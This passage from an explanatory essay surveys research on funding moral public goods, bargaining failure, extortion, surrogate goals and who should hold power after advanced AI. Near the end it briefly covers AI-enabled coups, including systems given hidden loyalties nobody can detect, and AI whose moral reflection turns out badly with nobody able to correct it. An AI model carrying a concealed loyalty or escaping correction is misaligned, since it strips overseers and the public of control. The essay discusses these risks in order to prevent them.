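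This result concerns goods that people can fund in any amount. Nishimura and Shinohara (2006) point out that volunteers can efficiently fund an all-or-nothing good, like a bridge, because one person's refusal may mean no bridge at all. But people can fund a civilisation of happy people in distant galaxies in any amount, and in the model with ten billion people, one refusal would reduce the consensus good by $9,900 out of $99 trillion. The proof also covers only some schemes in which people decide once. Forethought has spent less time on schemes with several rounds, where people can see who has already paid, and thinks one might work.

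Superintelligent AI could help by predicting exactly who would sign a unanimous contract and offering it only to them, so that nobody would refuse by mistake. But Forethought argues that a person who knows such an offer is coming could cheat by altering her own mind so that she no longer cares about the good. The designers of the contract will predict that she would refuse and leave her out, and the others will pay for something she originally wanted. The contract fails if everyone does this, because nobody will be willing to sign.

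The designers could commit in advance to include everyone who had ever cared about the good, provided they could check the history of people's values. People who changed their values would then only make the deal fail. But people could try to change their values before the designers committed, so each side would race to act first.

### Taxes

A tax solves the problem by removing the option to stay out. In Forethought's model, everyone would vote for a $9,900 tax on each person if nobody could be exempt, because it would raise everyone's satisfaction from 260 to 505. Forethought considers taxation the best available way to pay for moral public goods, despite its faults.

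One fault is that people have to pay for things they don't value. Suppose only six billion of the ten billion people care about the consensus good. If those six billion could bind only themselves, they would each pay about $9,720, and their satisfaction would be about 308, compared with 505 if they taxed everyone. Taxing everyone would lower the other four billion's satisfaction from 260 to 10. The majority would therefore have a strong reason to tax people who get nothing in return. Friedman similarly worried that voters might turn his negative income tax from a way for most people to help an unfortunate few into a way for a majority to enrich itself. He saw no remedy except the electorate's goodwill and self-restraint.

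Taxes can also displace gifts. *Pareto optimal redistribution and private charity* (Warr 1982) shows that when donors care only about how much the poor receive, they give a dollar less for every dollar the state takes from them and gives to the poor. A small tax therefore leaves the poor with the same amount. To increase it, the state has to tax enough to replace private giving entirely, or change the incentive to give, for example by adding to each donation. In Forethought's model nobody gives anything before the tax, so the tax has no gifts to displace.

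The tax also has to cover enough people. If three governments each ruled a third of the ten billion, a dollar from every citizen of one of them would be worth about 0.017 to each citizen, less than a dollar spent on copies would be. All three electorates would vote against the tax unless their governments could bind each other by treaty.

### Cooperating with people beyond reach

People may be able to pay for consensus goods without contracts or taxes. The decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld developed this idea in 2017, and its supporters now call it evidential cooperation in large worlds. It depends on a disputed question about rational choice. Under causal decision theory, people should choose the act with the best expected effects, whereas under evidential decision theory they should choose the act that would be the best news, including news about things the act can't affect.

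Suppose the million galaxy owners all think alike and decide at the same moment in separate rooms. An owner who follows causal decision theory makes copies, because that gains her 999 points whatever the others do. An owner who follows evidential decision theory reasons that the others have almost certainly made the same choice as she has. She compares the 1,000 points she gets if everyone makes copies with the million she gets if everyone switches, so she switches. The others need not be very similar to her. If her switch makes every other owner just 0.1 percentage points more likely to have switched, she expects to gain slightly more than she gives up.

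"Large worlds" refers to the possibility that reality contains vast numbers of other decision-makers, whether in parts of the universe too distant for any signal to reach us, in other branches of quantum mechanics, or in other universes. We can't trade with them or check what they do, but if some of them reason as we do, our choices are evidence about theirs. A person who spends a dollar on a consensus good learns that many others have probably done the same, and she values what they create. If she spends it on copies of herself instead, the others have probably made copies of themselves, which are worthless to her unless they are exact duplicates of her.

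Forethought measures the benefit by dividing the number of similar decision-makers who share her consensus values by the number who share her private ones. Suppose 10¹⁵ decision-makers choose as she does and value the same consensus good, and a million of them are her exact duplicates. The ratio is a billion, so she should switch to the consensus good unless she values the private good more than a billion times as much. If her choice were only 1% as informative about the others as about her duplicates, the ratio would be ten million. Forethought thinks the ratio could exceed 10³⁰.

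Free-riding would then make no sense, because someone who kept her money would have to expect everyone like her to do the same. The distribution of power on Earth would also matter much less. A single ruler gives nothing in Forethought's main model, but she might give nearly everything if she took distant decision-makers into account.

All this requires a very large world that contains many minds like ours, and people who care about what happens in places they will never observe. These people must also accept evidential reasoning, which many philosophers reject. In a standard example, a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. Refusing a cigarette would be evidence that one lacks the gene, but it wouldn't prevent cancer. Critics say that people make the same mistake if they pay for a consensus good because of what their choice indicates about strangers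 in another universe. Defenders can reply that in the galaxy example, the owners who reason evidentially end up a thousand times better off than a group that reasons causally.

Someone who accepts the theory may still doubt how much evidence her choice gives her about other people's choices. It may be evidence only about people who have studied the same argument and found it convincing. The people most like her may also share her private values, which would make the ratio much smaller, and Davidson, Taylor and MacAskill disagree about how strong this link is. If reality is infinite, both numbers in the ratio may be infinite, which would leave the ratio undefined. Finally, a multiplier of 10³⁰ is so large that someone who multiplied the stakes by the odds would act on the argument even if she gave it a one-in-a-billion chance of being right. That is a reason to distrust either the argument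 or this way of using it.

We also don't know what such distant partners would want. They would be far more varied than humans, so a good that appealed to all of them might be closer to what is objectively best than anything humans would choose alone. But the only values shared by civilisations that can reason in this way might be survival, growth and knowledge, because these help with almost any project, and a ruler who cooperated with them could then fill her galaxies with things that nobody enjoys.

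## When does bargaining fail or make the future worse?

The deals described so far would benefit everyone who signs them, but people often fail to make them and sometimes fight over things they could have divided. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders would ever do this, since both sides always lose something in a war.

In his example, two people can keep $100 if they agree how to split it. Alternatively, they can fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each a 50% chance of winning the whole $100. A fight is therefore worth $30 to each on average, and both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than that. In general, if one side wins with probability *p*, and fighting costs the two sides *c*₁ and *c*₂ as shares of the prize, both prefer any split that gives that side between *p* − *c*₁ and *p* + *c*₂.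 The range is as wide as the combined cost of fighting, so it never disappears completely. (This assumes that neither side likes to gamble, unlike Tomasik's agent who would rather have an even chance of everything than half for certain.)

### Why rational people miss a deal

People sometimes fail to reach a deal because they disagree about who would win a fight. Suppose two sides want the same $100, and fighting costs each of them $20. If each is sure of winning, each expects $80 from a fight, and no split of $100 can give both that much. Fearon argues that fully rational people with the same information would agree about the odds, so if they disagree, at least one side must know something the other doesn't. They could share what they know, but each has a reason to bluff.

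Suppose a woman makes her rival one final offer on how to split $100. She thinks there is an 80% chance that a fight would cost him $20 and a 20% chance that it would cost him $5. If she offers $45, he will accept in either case, and she will keep $55. If she offers $30, he will accept only if fighting would cost him $20. She then has an 80% chance of keeping $70 and a 20% chance of a fight worth $30 to her, which averages $62. So she makes the lower offer, even though it carries a 20% risk of a fight. Her rival can't change her mind by saying that fighting would cost him only $5, because he would say the same if it cost $20.

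Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at 50% if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japan's boasts about its army, and if Japan had revealed its war plan, the plan might have stopped working.

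Bargaining may also fail when people agree about the odds but can't trust each other's promises. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight, though each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. The prospect of future dealings doesn't help, because a gunslinger who wrongly trusts the other may not survive to retaliate. In the $100 example, suppose whoever attacks first has a 75% chance of winning. A surprise attack is then worth $55 to each side, and no split gives both that much. Fearon doubts that leaders often reason this way. European leaders in July 1914 held extreme views about the advantage of striking first, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks a first-strike advantage more often makes other disputes harder to settle.

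He considers fear of a rising power more important. Suppose two countries will have $100 to divide this year and another $100 next year, and a war now would give the winner both. The declining country has an 80% chance of winning now but only a 10% chance next year. If a war costs each side $20, fighting now is worth $140 to the declining country and $20 to the rising one. Both would do better if the rising country gave up the whole $100 this year and $45 next year. But by next year a war would cost the declining country more than it could expect to win, so the rising country would have no reason to pay. The declining country foresees this and attacks now. Powell (2006) finds the same mechanism in pre-emptive attacks and in disputes over places that affect future power, such as Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis. In each case, a large and rapid shift in power can cause bargaining to fail.

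Finally, some things may be impossible to divide. The dispute that led to the Franco-Prussian War concerned which prince would take the Spanish throne, and only one person can be king. Fearon finds this explanation less convincing, because one side can usually compensate the other with money or a concession on another issue. The two sides can also draw lots, as Mafia bosses have done to share out construction contracts. He thinks that when an issue seems indivisible, domestic politics is usually the cause. In the far future, groups could easily divide the stars among themselves, but might find it harder to divide a single constitution that covers all of them.

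### Which failures could technology remove?

Forethought expects superintelligent AI to make unbreakable contracts possible, which would deal with most problems of trust. The rising country could bind itself to pay the $45, and the gunslingers could bind themselves not to shoot. Such contracts would also make lotteries more useful, since the loser could not refuse to accept the result. But they must be available before power shifts. If the same technology suddenly makes one group far stronger than the others, the others may attack before anyone can sign.

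Reliable commitments can also cause fights. Suppose two parties are bargaining over 100 stars, and each can irrevocably instruct its delegate to demand 70. Each may do so hoping the other will find out in time and settle for 30. If both give the instruction before either finds out, no deal is possible.

Technology might do less about hidden information. Better forecasting would remove honest mistakes about the odds, but people would still have reasons to bluff. A machine that both sides trusted could inspect their forces and report only each side's chance of winning, which would have let Japan reveal its strength without revealing its plans. A bluffer would refuse the inspection, though refusing might reveal the bluff. It would be harder to measure how much a war would hurt someone, or how badly they want a galaxy. Free-riding would also remain, since people free-ride even when they know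 exactly what everyone wants.

### How a threat differs from a trade

If people can commit themselves to keep promises, they can also commit themselves to carry out threats. In an example from Forethought, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. She can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her resources, which she would use for things he doesn't value.

Suppose Bob owns 100 stars, and Alice demands 20 of them. If he refuses, she will fill one of her own stars with mistreated animals, which by his standard would cancel out the good that 30 of his stars do. Giving in leaves him with 80 stars, and refusing leaves him with the equivalent of 70 if she carries out the threat. If Alice had never existed, he would have had 100. In a trade, each side considers the world at least as good as it would have been without the deal, but Bob will probably think the threat has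 made the world worse whatever he decides.

Alice gains nothing by carrying out the threat after Bob has refused, and she loses a star, so the threat works only if she has committed to it in advance. If Bob can show her beforehand that he will never give in, she has no reason to threaten him. But she may not believe him, or both may commit themselves before either learns of the other's commitment. The animals then suffer, and Alice and Bob, like rational states at war, end up with an outcome that both would have preferred to avoid.

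Alice could instead threaten to destroy something Bob values, or to withhold something good that she could easily provide. Forethought finds these threats less worrying because Alice can usually put more pressure on Bob with the same resources by threatening to cause harm.

### Why people with good values may lose most

If someone cares only about her own stars, an extortionist has to attack those stars, and she can defend them. But anyone with a star and some animals can extort a person who cares about animals everywhere, by threatening to harm those animals without going near that person's property. If an altruist cares about every being in the universe, everyone else in it can threaten him this way.

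Forethought adds that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to make threats themselves. They would then lose resources to extortion without gaining any from it, and could lose most of what they had even if nobody carried out a threat. For example, an altruist who gives up a tenth of her remaining stars to each of ten extortionists in turn is left with about 35% of them. These losses would also weaken the mixed route.

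Someone with good values can still be hard to extort. An altruist who believes that giving in encourages more threats may refuse on principle, and extortionists who know this may leave her alone. Some consequentialists might also be willing to make threats themselves if they thought the results would be good, but an altruist who wins resources this way may sometimes have to carry out the harm she threatened.

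### What executed threats do to each moral view

How much damage executed threats would do depends on how a moral view adds up good and bad. Forethought considers views that differ in three ways: whether they put an upper limit on how good the future can be, whether they subtract the bad things from the good before applying that limit or value the two separately, and whether bad things weigh much more than good ones. Bad things could weigh more either because the view gives priority to suffering or because the same resources can produce more harm than good.

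The table shows whether Forethought judges that trade would lead to a mostly-great future on each view. The middle column assumes that executed threats use a small but meaningful fraction of all resources.

| Moral view | With executed threats | Without executed threats |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit; good and bad weighed together; bad not much heavier | Likely | Likely |
| Upper limit; good and bad weighed together; bad much heavier | Unlikely | Likely |
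| Upper limit; good and bad weighed separately; lower limit at least as large | Unlikely, and worth zero at most | Likely |
| Upper limit; good and bad weighed separately; no lower limit, or a much larger one | Unlikely, and probably worse than extinction | Likely |
| No upper limit; bad not much heavier | Unlikely, unless the view is unusually resource-compatible with others | Unlikely |
| No upper limit; bad much heavier | Unlikely | Unlikely |

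The earlier example of a limited view, on which *g* good star systems have a value of *g*/(*g* + 1), helps to explain the results. Suppose there are 10²² systems and executed threats use 1% of them. If good and bad are weighed together and each bad system cancels one good system, a net 9.8 × 10²¹ good systems remain, so the future is still almost as good as possible. Threats would have to use nearly half of all resources to make it much worse.

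If a bad system counts 100 times as much as a good one, threats that use 1% of the systems slightly outweigh all the good, and the future is worse than extinction. If threats use 0.9%, the good outweighs the bad by the equivalent of about 9 × 10²⁰ good systems, and the future is close to ideal. Forethought's pessimism about this kind of view therefore depends heavily on how common executed threats are.

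When good and bad are weighed separately, and the upper and lower limits are equally far from zero, a large civilisation will come close to both limits, and they will cancel out. The scale of the threats hardly matters, because even if they used only a trillionth of the systems, that would be ten billion bad systems, more than enough to come close to the lower limit. If there is no lower limit, additional good soon adds almost nothing, while each additional bad system makes the future worse.

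On views with no upper limit, trade may already fail because so many other people want the same galaxies. Suppose those problems were solved, threats used a share *t* of all resources, and everything else went to the best possible use. If bad things count *w* times as much as good ones, the value of the future would be

1 − *t* − *wt*.

With *t* at 1%, this is 0.98 when good and bad count equally, so threats would cost only two percentage points, as Forethought notes. With *w* at 100, it is −0.01. Threats would push the future below the mostly-great level of 0.5 if they used more than 25% of resources in the case where *w* is 1, but only about 0.5% in the case where *w* is 100. (The exception for resource-compatible views should also hold when nobody carries out threats, since preventing them would not make such a view harder to satisfy.)

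Nobody knows which of these percentages is realistic. Forethought doesn't estimate how often people would carry out threats, and says it hasn't studied the subject in depth. Researchers are reluctant to publish on threats because learning about them can make people more likely to use them, which is partly why so little public writing exists. Their caution may prevent some harm, but it also makes it hard for others to check how large the danger is.

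### Can anyone prevent the harm?

The simplest remedy is an enforceable ban on threats. Most legal systems already punish blackmail and threats of violence, and many let people escape contracts they signed under duress. But Forethought points out that no legal system has yet ruled out every threat that could destroy value, which suggests that the line between trade and extortion may be hard to draw. For example, if Bob pays Alice to close an animal farm, that is a trade if she would have farmed anyway and extortion if she planned the farm only to be paid for closing it. As with Ord's counterfactual trust, a court can't check which is true. It's also unclear whether everyone would accept such a ban or whether it would last, because people who expect to gain from threats have a reason to oppose it.

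Another proposal would let threats happen but make them harmless. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld suggested this in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann later named the idea "surrogate goals". In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines that Bob, a potential victim, starts to care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Alice could then threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to mistreat animals. If Bob refused her demand and she carried out the threat, the result would be a useless lump of metal. Such spheres don't occur naturally, so the new goal would not otherwise affect Bob's life.

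Bob would still lose his stars whenever he gave in. He has to be as willing to give in over the sphere as over the animals, or Alice will go back to threatening the animals. She must also believe that his new goal is real, but once he has it, he has a reason to keep it secret, since advertising it invites threats. Making the sphere should be about as easy as carrying out the original threat. If it is harder, Alice will prefer to threaten the animals, and if it is easier, she may threaten him more often. She could also threaten both at once to increase the pressure. Baumann suggests having Bob mind larger spheres more, so that she would do this by threatening to use more platinum instead.

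People can't easily choose to care about a sphere, so Baumann thinks the idea is more realistic for advanced AI systems, whose designers could build in the goal from the start. It might also become possible to verify the goal by faithfully simulating the system. But in a later post, *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann names private information as a key obstacle. Neither side is likely to know exactly how attractive the other finds each threat, so it is hard to design a surrogate that an extortionist will reliably prefer.

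Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, study a more general approach for people who bargain through representatives. They ask whether these people can change their representatives' instructions in a way that is sure to leave nobody worse off, without predicting how the representatives will bargain. Suppose two owners' representatives might end up in a war in which each owner would lose 20 stars. The owners could tell them to fight a mock war instead, in which each owner loses one star, but to try as hard to avoid it as they would a real one. If the representatives would have gone to war 10% of the time, they will now hold a mock war 10% of the time. Even without knowing that percentage, the owners can see that they will be better off whenever fighting breaks out and no worse off otherwise.

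This depends on the delegates treating the mock war exactly like the real one. If they secretly know that it does little damage, they may make bolder demands and fight more often. The owners also have to agree on the change and trust each other to make it. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that the other side can check by watching what happens, including a form of disarmament in which players promise not to take certain actions. Its proofs also typically need assumptions about how people play, such as that they will play two games with the same structure in the same way. Checking a promise afterwards also offers little protection if the side that breaks it has already won.

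## What should people do now under each answer?

People who expect bargaining to make the future good should want it to work well. For them, Christiano lists keeping society running smoothly, making governments effective and markets efficient, managing the harm that deals do to outsiders, and helping people notice what really makes them happy. People who instead hope altruists will make the future good might try to change what future people value, increase the influence of those who share their values, or make sure that altruists have what they need when they begin their projects.

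Christiano was more concerned with helping the future proceed without disruption than with the options on the second list, even though he thinks altruists will create most of the future's value. He expects patient altruists to gain influence anyway. Suppose they will eventually control 80% of all resources, everyone else will create 1% as much value per unit, and there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything of value. On a scale where 1 is the value of a future controlled entirely by altruists, the future without the catastrophe is worth about 0.80, so removing the risk adds 0.08. To gain as much by spreading altruism with the risk still in place, he would have to raise the altruists' eventual share by about nine percentage points.

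Christiano says he would work on making altruism win if he thought it was unlikely to. If altruists would eventually control only 20%, removing the risk would add about 0.02, and raising their share by a little over two points would do as much good. So anyone who doubts that selection will favour altruists, because fanatics may spread faster or because time is short, also has reason to doubt his practical conclusion. He still thought it was worth trying to spread altruism faster, mainly to make disruptions less likely.

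Forethought, drawing on Trammell, adds that a world that needs saving from extinction is probably badly coordinated or poorly run, so its future may be worse than average. If rescued worlds were only half as good as others, removing the risk in the first example would add 0.04 instead of 0.08.

### What small changes are worth

Most of the work on both lists would change one of two numbers. One is *a*, the share of all resources that altruists control. The other is *e*, the value that everyone else creates with a unit of resources, as a fraction of what altruists would create with it (in other words, 1/*k*). Better laws and markets might raise *e*, while recruiting and equipping altruists raises *a*. The earlier formula for a future without trade then becomes

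*a* + (1 − *a*)*e* = 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *e*).

A small increase in *a* raises the value by (1 − *e*) times that increase, and a small increase in *e* raises it by (1 − *a*) times that increase. The table shows one case where altruists control a fifth of everything and other people create very little value, and another where altruists are rare but everyone else creates a fair amount.

| Change | *a* = 20%, *e* = 1% | *a* = 1%, *e* = 40% |
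|---|---|---|
| None (value at the start) | 0.208 | 0.406 |
| *a* rises by one percentage point | +0.0099 | +0.0060 |
| *e* rises by one percentage point | +0.0080 | +0.0099 |
| *a* rises by a tenth of itself | +0.0198 | +0.0006 |
| *e* rises by a tenth of itself | +0.0008 | +0.0396 |

The better choice is less than twice as good as the worse one when changes are measured in percentage points, but 25 times as good in the first case and 66 times as good in the second when they are measured in proportion to the starting values. So if movements and institutions tend to grow in proportion to their present size, people should work on whichever number is already larger.

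The cost of each change probably matters more than either starting value. In the first case, raising *a* is better unless a point of *a* costs more than about 1.24 times as much as a point of *e*. In the second case, raising *a* is better only if a point of *a* costs less than about 0.61 times as much. Nobody knows the costs, and the two could easily differ by a factor of a hundred.

Trade can reverse the comparison between *a* and *e*. In the earlier model with home and distant resources, trade multiplied the altruists' resources by nine. If it does the same in the second case, altruists who start with 1% end up with 9%, and the future is worth about 0.45. Another point of *a* then adds 0.054, about six times as much as another point of *e*. If extortionists instead take 65% of whatever altruists own, another point of *a* adds only 0.002, and altruists would do better to prevent the threats.

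The formula also works when other people do net harm. If *a* is 1% and *e* is −10%, the future is worth −0.089. Doubling the altruists' share would add 0.011, while persuading everyone else to stop doing harm would add 0.099.

### Should people try to spread their values?

That last case resembles the argument in *Why I Prioritize Moral Circle Expansion Over Reducing Extinction Risk* (Anthis, 2018). Anthis, a co-founder of the Sentience Institute, thinks we should worry more about the quality of future lives than their number, and especially about suffering on a scale far beyond anything seen on Earth so far. Anthis therefore tentatively prioritises moral circle expansion, which means increasing people's concern for sentient beings they now mostly ignore, over work on AI alignment. If the people who build advanced AI care about animals and digital minds, the civilisation that follows should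 be less likely to mistreat them.

A reader who commented on *Why I prioritize moral circle expansion* was not persuaded. Working backwards from the AI dystopias that Anthis wants to avoid, the reader found relatively few points where wider moral concern would make the crucial difference. For example, if the builders lose control of their AI systems, it may hardly matter how much they cared about animals.

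In *Against moral advocacy*, Christiano (2013) opposes trying to change society's long-term values, whether the aim is to make people care more about animals, God or their ancestors. He considers success far-fetched, but his main objection is that it would not be particularly desirable.

*Considerations for growing the pie* quotes some of his reasons. People with different values can use their resources to make the future better for everyone or to take a larger share of it for their own values, and all of them would prefer a world where everyone did the former. Suppose two movements each expect to control half of a future worth 100. Each can fund a project that adds 10 to the total, or a campaign that takes ten percentage points of the future from its rival. If both fund projects, each gets 60. If both campaign, the campaigns cancel out and each gets 50. If one campaigns while the other funds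 a project, the campaigner gets 60% of 110, or 66, and the other gets 44. Each movement does better by campaigning whatever the other does, so both may campaign and get 50 each instead of 60.

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Christiano asks whether we would make a perfect copy of ourselves much worse off, if the copy was made a few seconds ago and faced the same choice. Most of us would hesitate, since the copy will presumably do whatever we do. He then asks how different the other person must be before we stop cooperating. He would often cooperate even with no realistic hope of getting anything back, and he thinks the same reasoning may apply even more strongly to groups.

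Christiano also has a practical reason, which is that a cause most people consider good attracts help and meets little resistance. He thinks much of what altruists can hope to achieve depends on this support. He is also inclined to give some weight to what other people would want after reflection, even where it differs from what he would want.

These reasons are strongest when two groups want the same resources for different ends. They are weaker for Anthis's cause, because animals and digital minds have no share of the future to lose and can't campaign for one. Christiano also appeals to what people would choose if they didn't know whose position they would occupy. If they might occupy a chicken's position, they would be unlikely to ask advocates to leave human values alone.

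Concern for animals can conflict with other people's ideals, such as those of ecologists who want to preserve wild nature with all its suffering. Tomasik would rather compromise with such people than defeat them. He has strong reservations about space settlement, but he is willing to let others pursue it because they care about it a lot, and he hopes they will maintain safeguards against suffering in return. A deal like this might protect animals without changing anyone's values, though whoever has the most power would get the most from it.

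The case for advocacy also depends on when values become fixed. If people will reflect for thousands of years and then agree, an advocate today only brings the agreement forward. But Forethought warns that moral progress may depend on new generations replacing old ones, as Max Planck suggested scientific progress does. Once people can choose the preferences of the minds they create, they may give those minds the moral views of the time. They may also alter themselves. A zealot could make his faith unshakeable, and ordinary people might face pressure to prove their loyalty by doing something similar. If values become fixed in these ways this century, a small shift in concern for digital minds could last as long as civilisation does.

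In *Beware underestimating the probability of very bad outcomes*, Vinding cites history as a reason to doubt that humanity is bound to become more compassionate. But an advocate who shares this doubt could also work to keep values from becoming fixed too early. People with opposing values have a reason to support that work, and Christiano's objection doesn't apply to it.

### Who should hold power?

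The first recommendation in MacAskill's *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025) is to prevent autocracy. The formula alone doesn't support this recommendation. Suppose 1% of people are altruists and *e* is 0.01. If everyone owns an equal share and nobody trades, the future is worth 0.0199. If one person chosen at random owns everything, there is a 1% chance of a future worth 1 and a 99% chance of one worth 0.01, so the expected value is also 0.0199.

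Trade makes shared power better than rule by one randomly chosen person, when the two would otherwise be tied. If trade multiplies the altruists' resources by nine, shared power produces a future worth about 0.099, while a lone ruler has nobody to trade with. A real ruler also wouldn't be chosen at random, and people who seize power may be less likely than average to be altruists. The advantage of shared power is even larger for people whose values are easy to satisfy. A group that makes up 1% of people and needs only 1% of all resources could be certain of getting nearly everything it wants if power is shared, but might have only a one in a hundred chance of getting what it wants under a random ruler.

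On the other hand, a lone ruler has no rivals to threaten him, and he can pay for things that separate owners would leave for each other to fund. The hundred people who loved the same cathedral, for example, spent far less on it separately than a single owner would have, but far more when they acted together. Dividing power among people who have no way to act together could therefore make the future worse, which is a reason to protect taxes, treaties and other means of coordination along with the division of power.

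In the comments on *How to make the future better*, MacAskill's forum summary, a reader challenged his claim that a dictator probably wouldn't have good moral views and would then have no one to trade with. The reader replied that a dictator might still cooperate with civilisations beyond reach, and worried more that competition among many powers would derail progress in philosophy and make humanity miss such opportunities. This reply depends on the disputed reasoning behind that kind of cooperation. A dictator could also derail philosophy by silencing people who disagreed with him.

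Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* argues that superintelligence tends to concentrate power. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any intellectual work people can.) Human labour would soon lose its value, and whoever could pay for the most computing would have the best advice. A ruler who no longer needs people as soldiers or taxpayers has less reason to listen to them.

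Forethought draws on an analysis of AI-enabled coups by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, who identify three dangers. Developers could make AI systems loyal to one leader instead of an institution. Someone could give the systems a loyalty that nobody can detect. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI good enough at strategy, hacking or weapons design to help them seize power.

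To reduce these dangers, MacAskill suggests requiring AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, testing them for hidden loyalties, and limiting what even senior executives can do with them. Governments could buy military AI from several suppliers and have several branches oversee it. He also wants citizens to have superintelligent advisers, so they know how to defend their share of power.

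MacAskill also worries about existing autocracies. People could build communication tools that are hard to censor, protect AI models from theft, and discourage American companies from building huge data centres in autocratic countries. But even a democracy could become autocratic once it no longer needed its citizens' labour, so he does not want any single country to dominate. He wants other democracies to build more data centres and play a larger part in making chips. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan already control essential or nearly essential parts of chip production, and would have considerable bargaining power while chips were scarce. He admits that some of these measures could intensify an arms race.

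### Should altruists seek power for themselves?

If the target is narrow and nobody else will come to share your values, the future will be nearly worthless by your standards unless you control it. That might seem a reason to seek as much power as you can. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse respond by comparing three scenarios. In the first, almost nobody with different starting values converges, even under good conditions. In the second, humans converge with each other but generally not with aliens or AI systems. In the third, a fairly large fraction of humans, aliens and AI systems converge. They think it unlikely that only humans will converge, so they compare almost no convergence with broad convergence.

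Suppose there is almost no convergence, you have a billionth of all power, and the future is on course to achieve a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if you controlled everything. The second figure is ten times larger because you might influence a major decision or gain from moral trade. If you spend your life seeking power and increase yours a hundredfold, the fraction of value achieved rises to a millionth.

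In the scenario with broad convergence, humanity has an assumed 80% chance of survival, and the future is worth 10% of its potential if humanity survives. MacAskill thinks you could spend your life raising the chance of survival by more than one part in 100,000, or the value of a surviving future by more than one part in a million. If he is right, you would do more good that way than by seeking power in the scenario with almost no convergence.

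The arithmetic is nearly right if we read both figures as absolute changes. Raising the chance of survival by 0.00001 gains 0.00001 × 0.1, or one part in a million. Raising the value of a surviving future by a millionth gains only 0.8 millionths, because the chance of survival is 0.8, so the second figure should be 1.25 parts in a million. The claim that one person can do this much is more doubtful, because at that rate 20,000 people could remove all risk to survival.

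The comparison also depends on how likely each scenario is. If almost no convergence is nine times as likely as broad convergence, you would have to raise the chance of survival by about one part in 11,000 for the two strategies to be equally good. Someone who is nearly certain that values won't converge might therefore reject the argument. MacAskill also focuses on broad convergence because he expects to care more about what happens on a cosmic scale if values converge, but he calls this reason much more debatable.

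The argument is also least effective against the people whose ambitions matter most, since according to a footnote it works only for people who are not already extremely powerful. Suppose a head of state or the owner of an AI company has a thousandth of all power and could increase it to a tenth. With almost no convergence, she gains at least 0.099 by her own standards. To match this under broad convergence, she would have to raise the value of a surviving future from 10% to about 22%. She may therefore need other reasons for restraint.

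*Considerations for growing the pie* suggests that readers might be wrong, and advises them to think of empowering their friends as empowering altruists who are about as reliable as anyone else and may keep disagreeing about important things. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* argues that most people would do worse, even by their own standards, if they locked in their current morals. It expresses hope that people competent enough to make advanced AI safe would also tend to see this and be willing to share control.

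A commenter on *Considerations for growing the pie* was much less hopeful. In his experience, the biggest winners persuade everyone else that enlarging the pie is virtuous, while arranging to take it once it is ready. He wanted more mechanisms that prevent this. For example, a free software licence stops a project's leader from shutting out the volunteers who wrote the code, and a cooperative stops a boss from dismissing early employees and keeping what they built. Altruists who give up power on principle should want such mechanisms in place first. The post itself allows for some self-defence, and says that people may have to claim part of the pie and answer cooperation with cooperation.

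### Recommendations for AI and institutions

MacAskill calls his near-term goal viatopia, a state of the world from which society can find its way to a near-best future even though nobody yet knows what that future is. He thinks such a society would probably face little risk of destroying itself, tolerate many moral views, keep many possible futures open, and reflect carefully before making major decisions. Either route, or the mixed route, could start from there.

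To keep options open, Forethought recommends that new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson wanted every law and constitution to lapse after 19 years. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, began under interim agreements. Negotiations to replace them started five years later, and the permanent agreements took effect four years after that. MacAskill says the temporary terms helped bring in countries other than the United States. He thinks similar terms would suit decisions we are not yet wise enough to make, such as what rights to give AI systems.

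Space is one of the most important cases. The sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country or company that claimed resources in the solar system early could outgrow all its rivals without a war. MacAskill suggests delaying such claims, perhaps through agreements that take effect once the space economy reaches 1% of Earth's. A new treaty could also make travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement. He expects little opposition to such a clause now, because most officials think large-scale settlement is very far off. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, a reader complained that work on space governance has achieved little so far. The reader also thought Forethought's vision of what would follow AGI was too specific, and asked how it avoids becoming an echo chamber.

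MacAskill would also slow down any very rapid improvement in AI, to give institutions time to react. Each country has a reason to break an agreement to slow down and race ahead, but he expects countries to notice when a rival speeds up. They can then respond in kind, which makes cooperation easier. He adds that most leaders would not want an economy that doubles every six months, because such fast growth could remove them from power.

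He also argues that 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie. This holds for leaders with saturating preferences. If a leader's satisfaction with *r* stars is *r*/(*r* + 1), then 800 of 1,000 stars give her 99.9% satisfaction, while an 80% chance of all 1,000 gives her an average of 80%. A leader with linear preferences would value the two equally, so only the cost and danger of the race would give her a reason to share.

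Whoever builds the first superintelligence will have to decide whom it obeys. If the system soon does nearly all the world's economic work, the board of the project that built it could become something like a world government. MacAskill therefore favours either a multilateral project, even if it includes only the United States and a few allies, or a national one that distributes power widely.

MacAskill also wants developers to think about what values AI systems should have, in addition to making them accept correction and stay under human control. 80,000 Hours' *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI* similarly recommends building AI systems that reflect on morality and want to act on their conclusions, and considers this no harder in principle than alignment. For the altruism route, such systems could be a large new population of altruists. They could also be dangerous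 if their reflection leads them to terrible conclusions and nobody can correct them, so it matters that MacAskill would keep human control as well.

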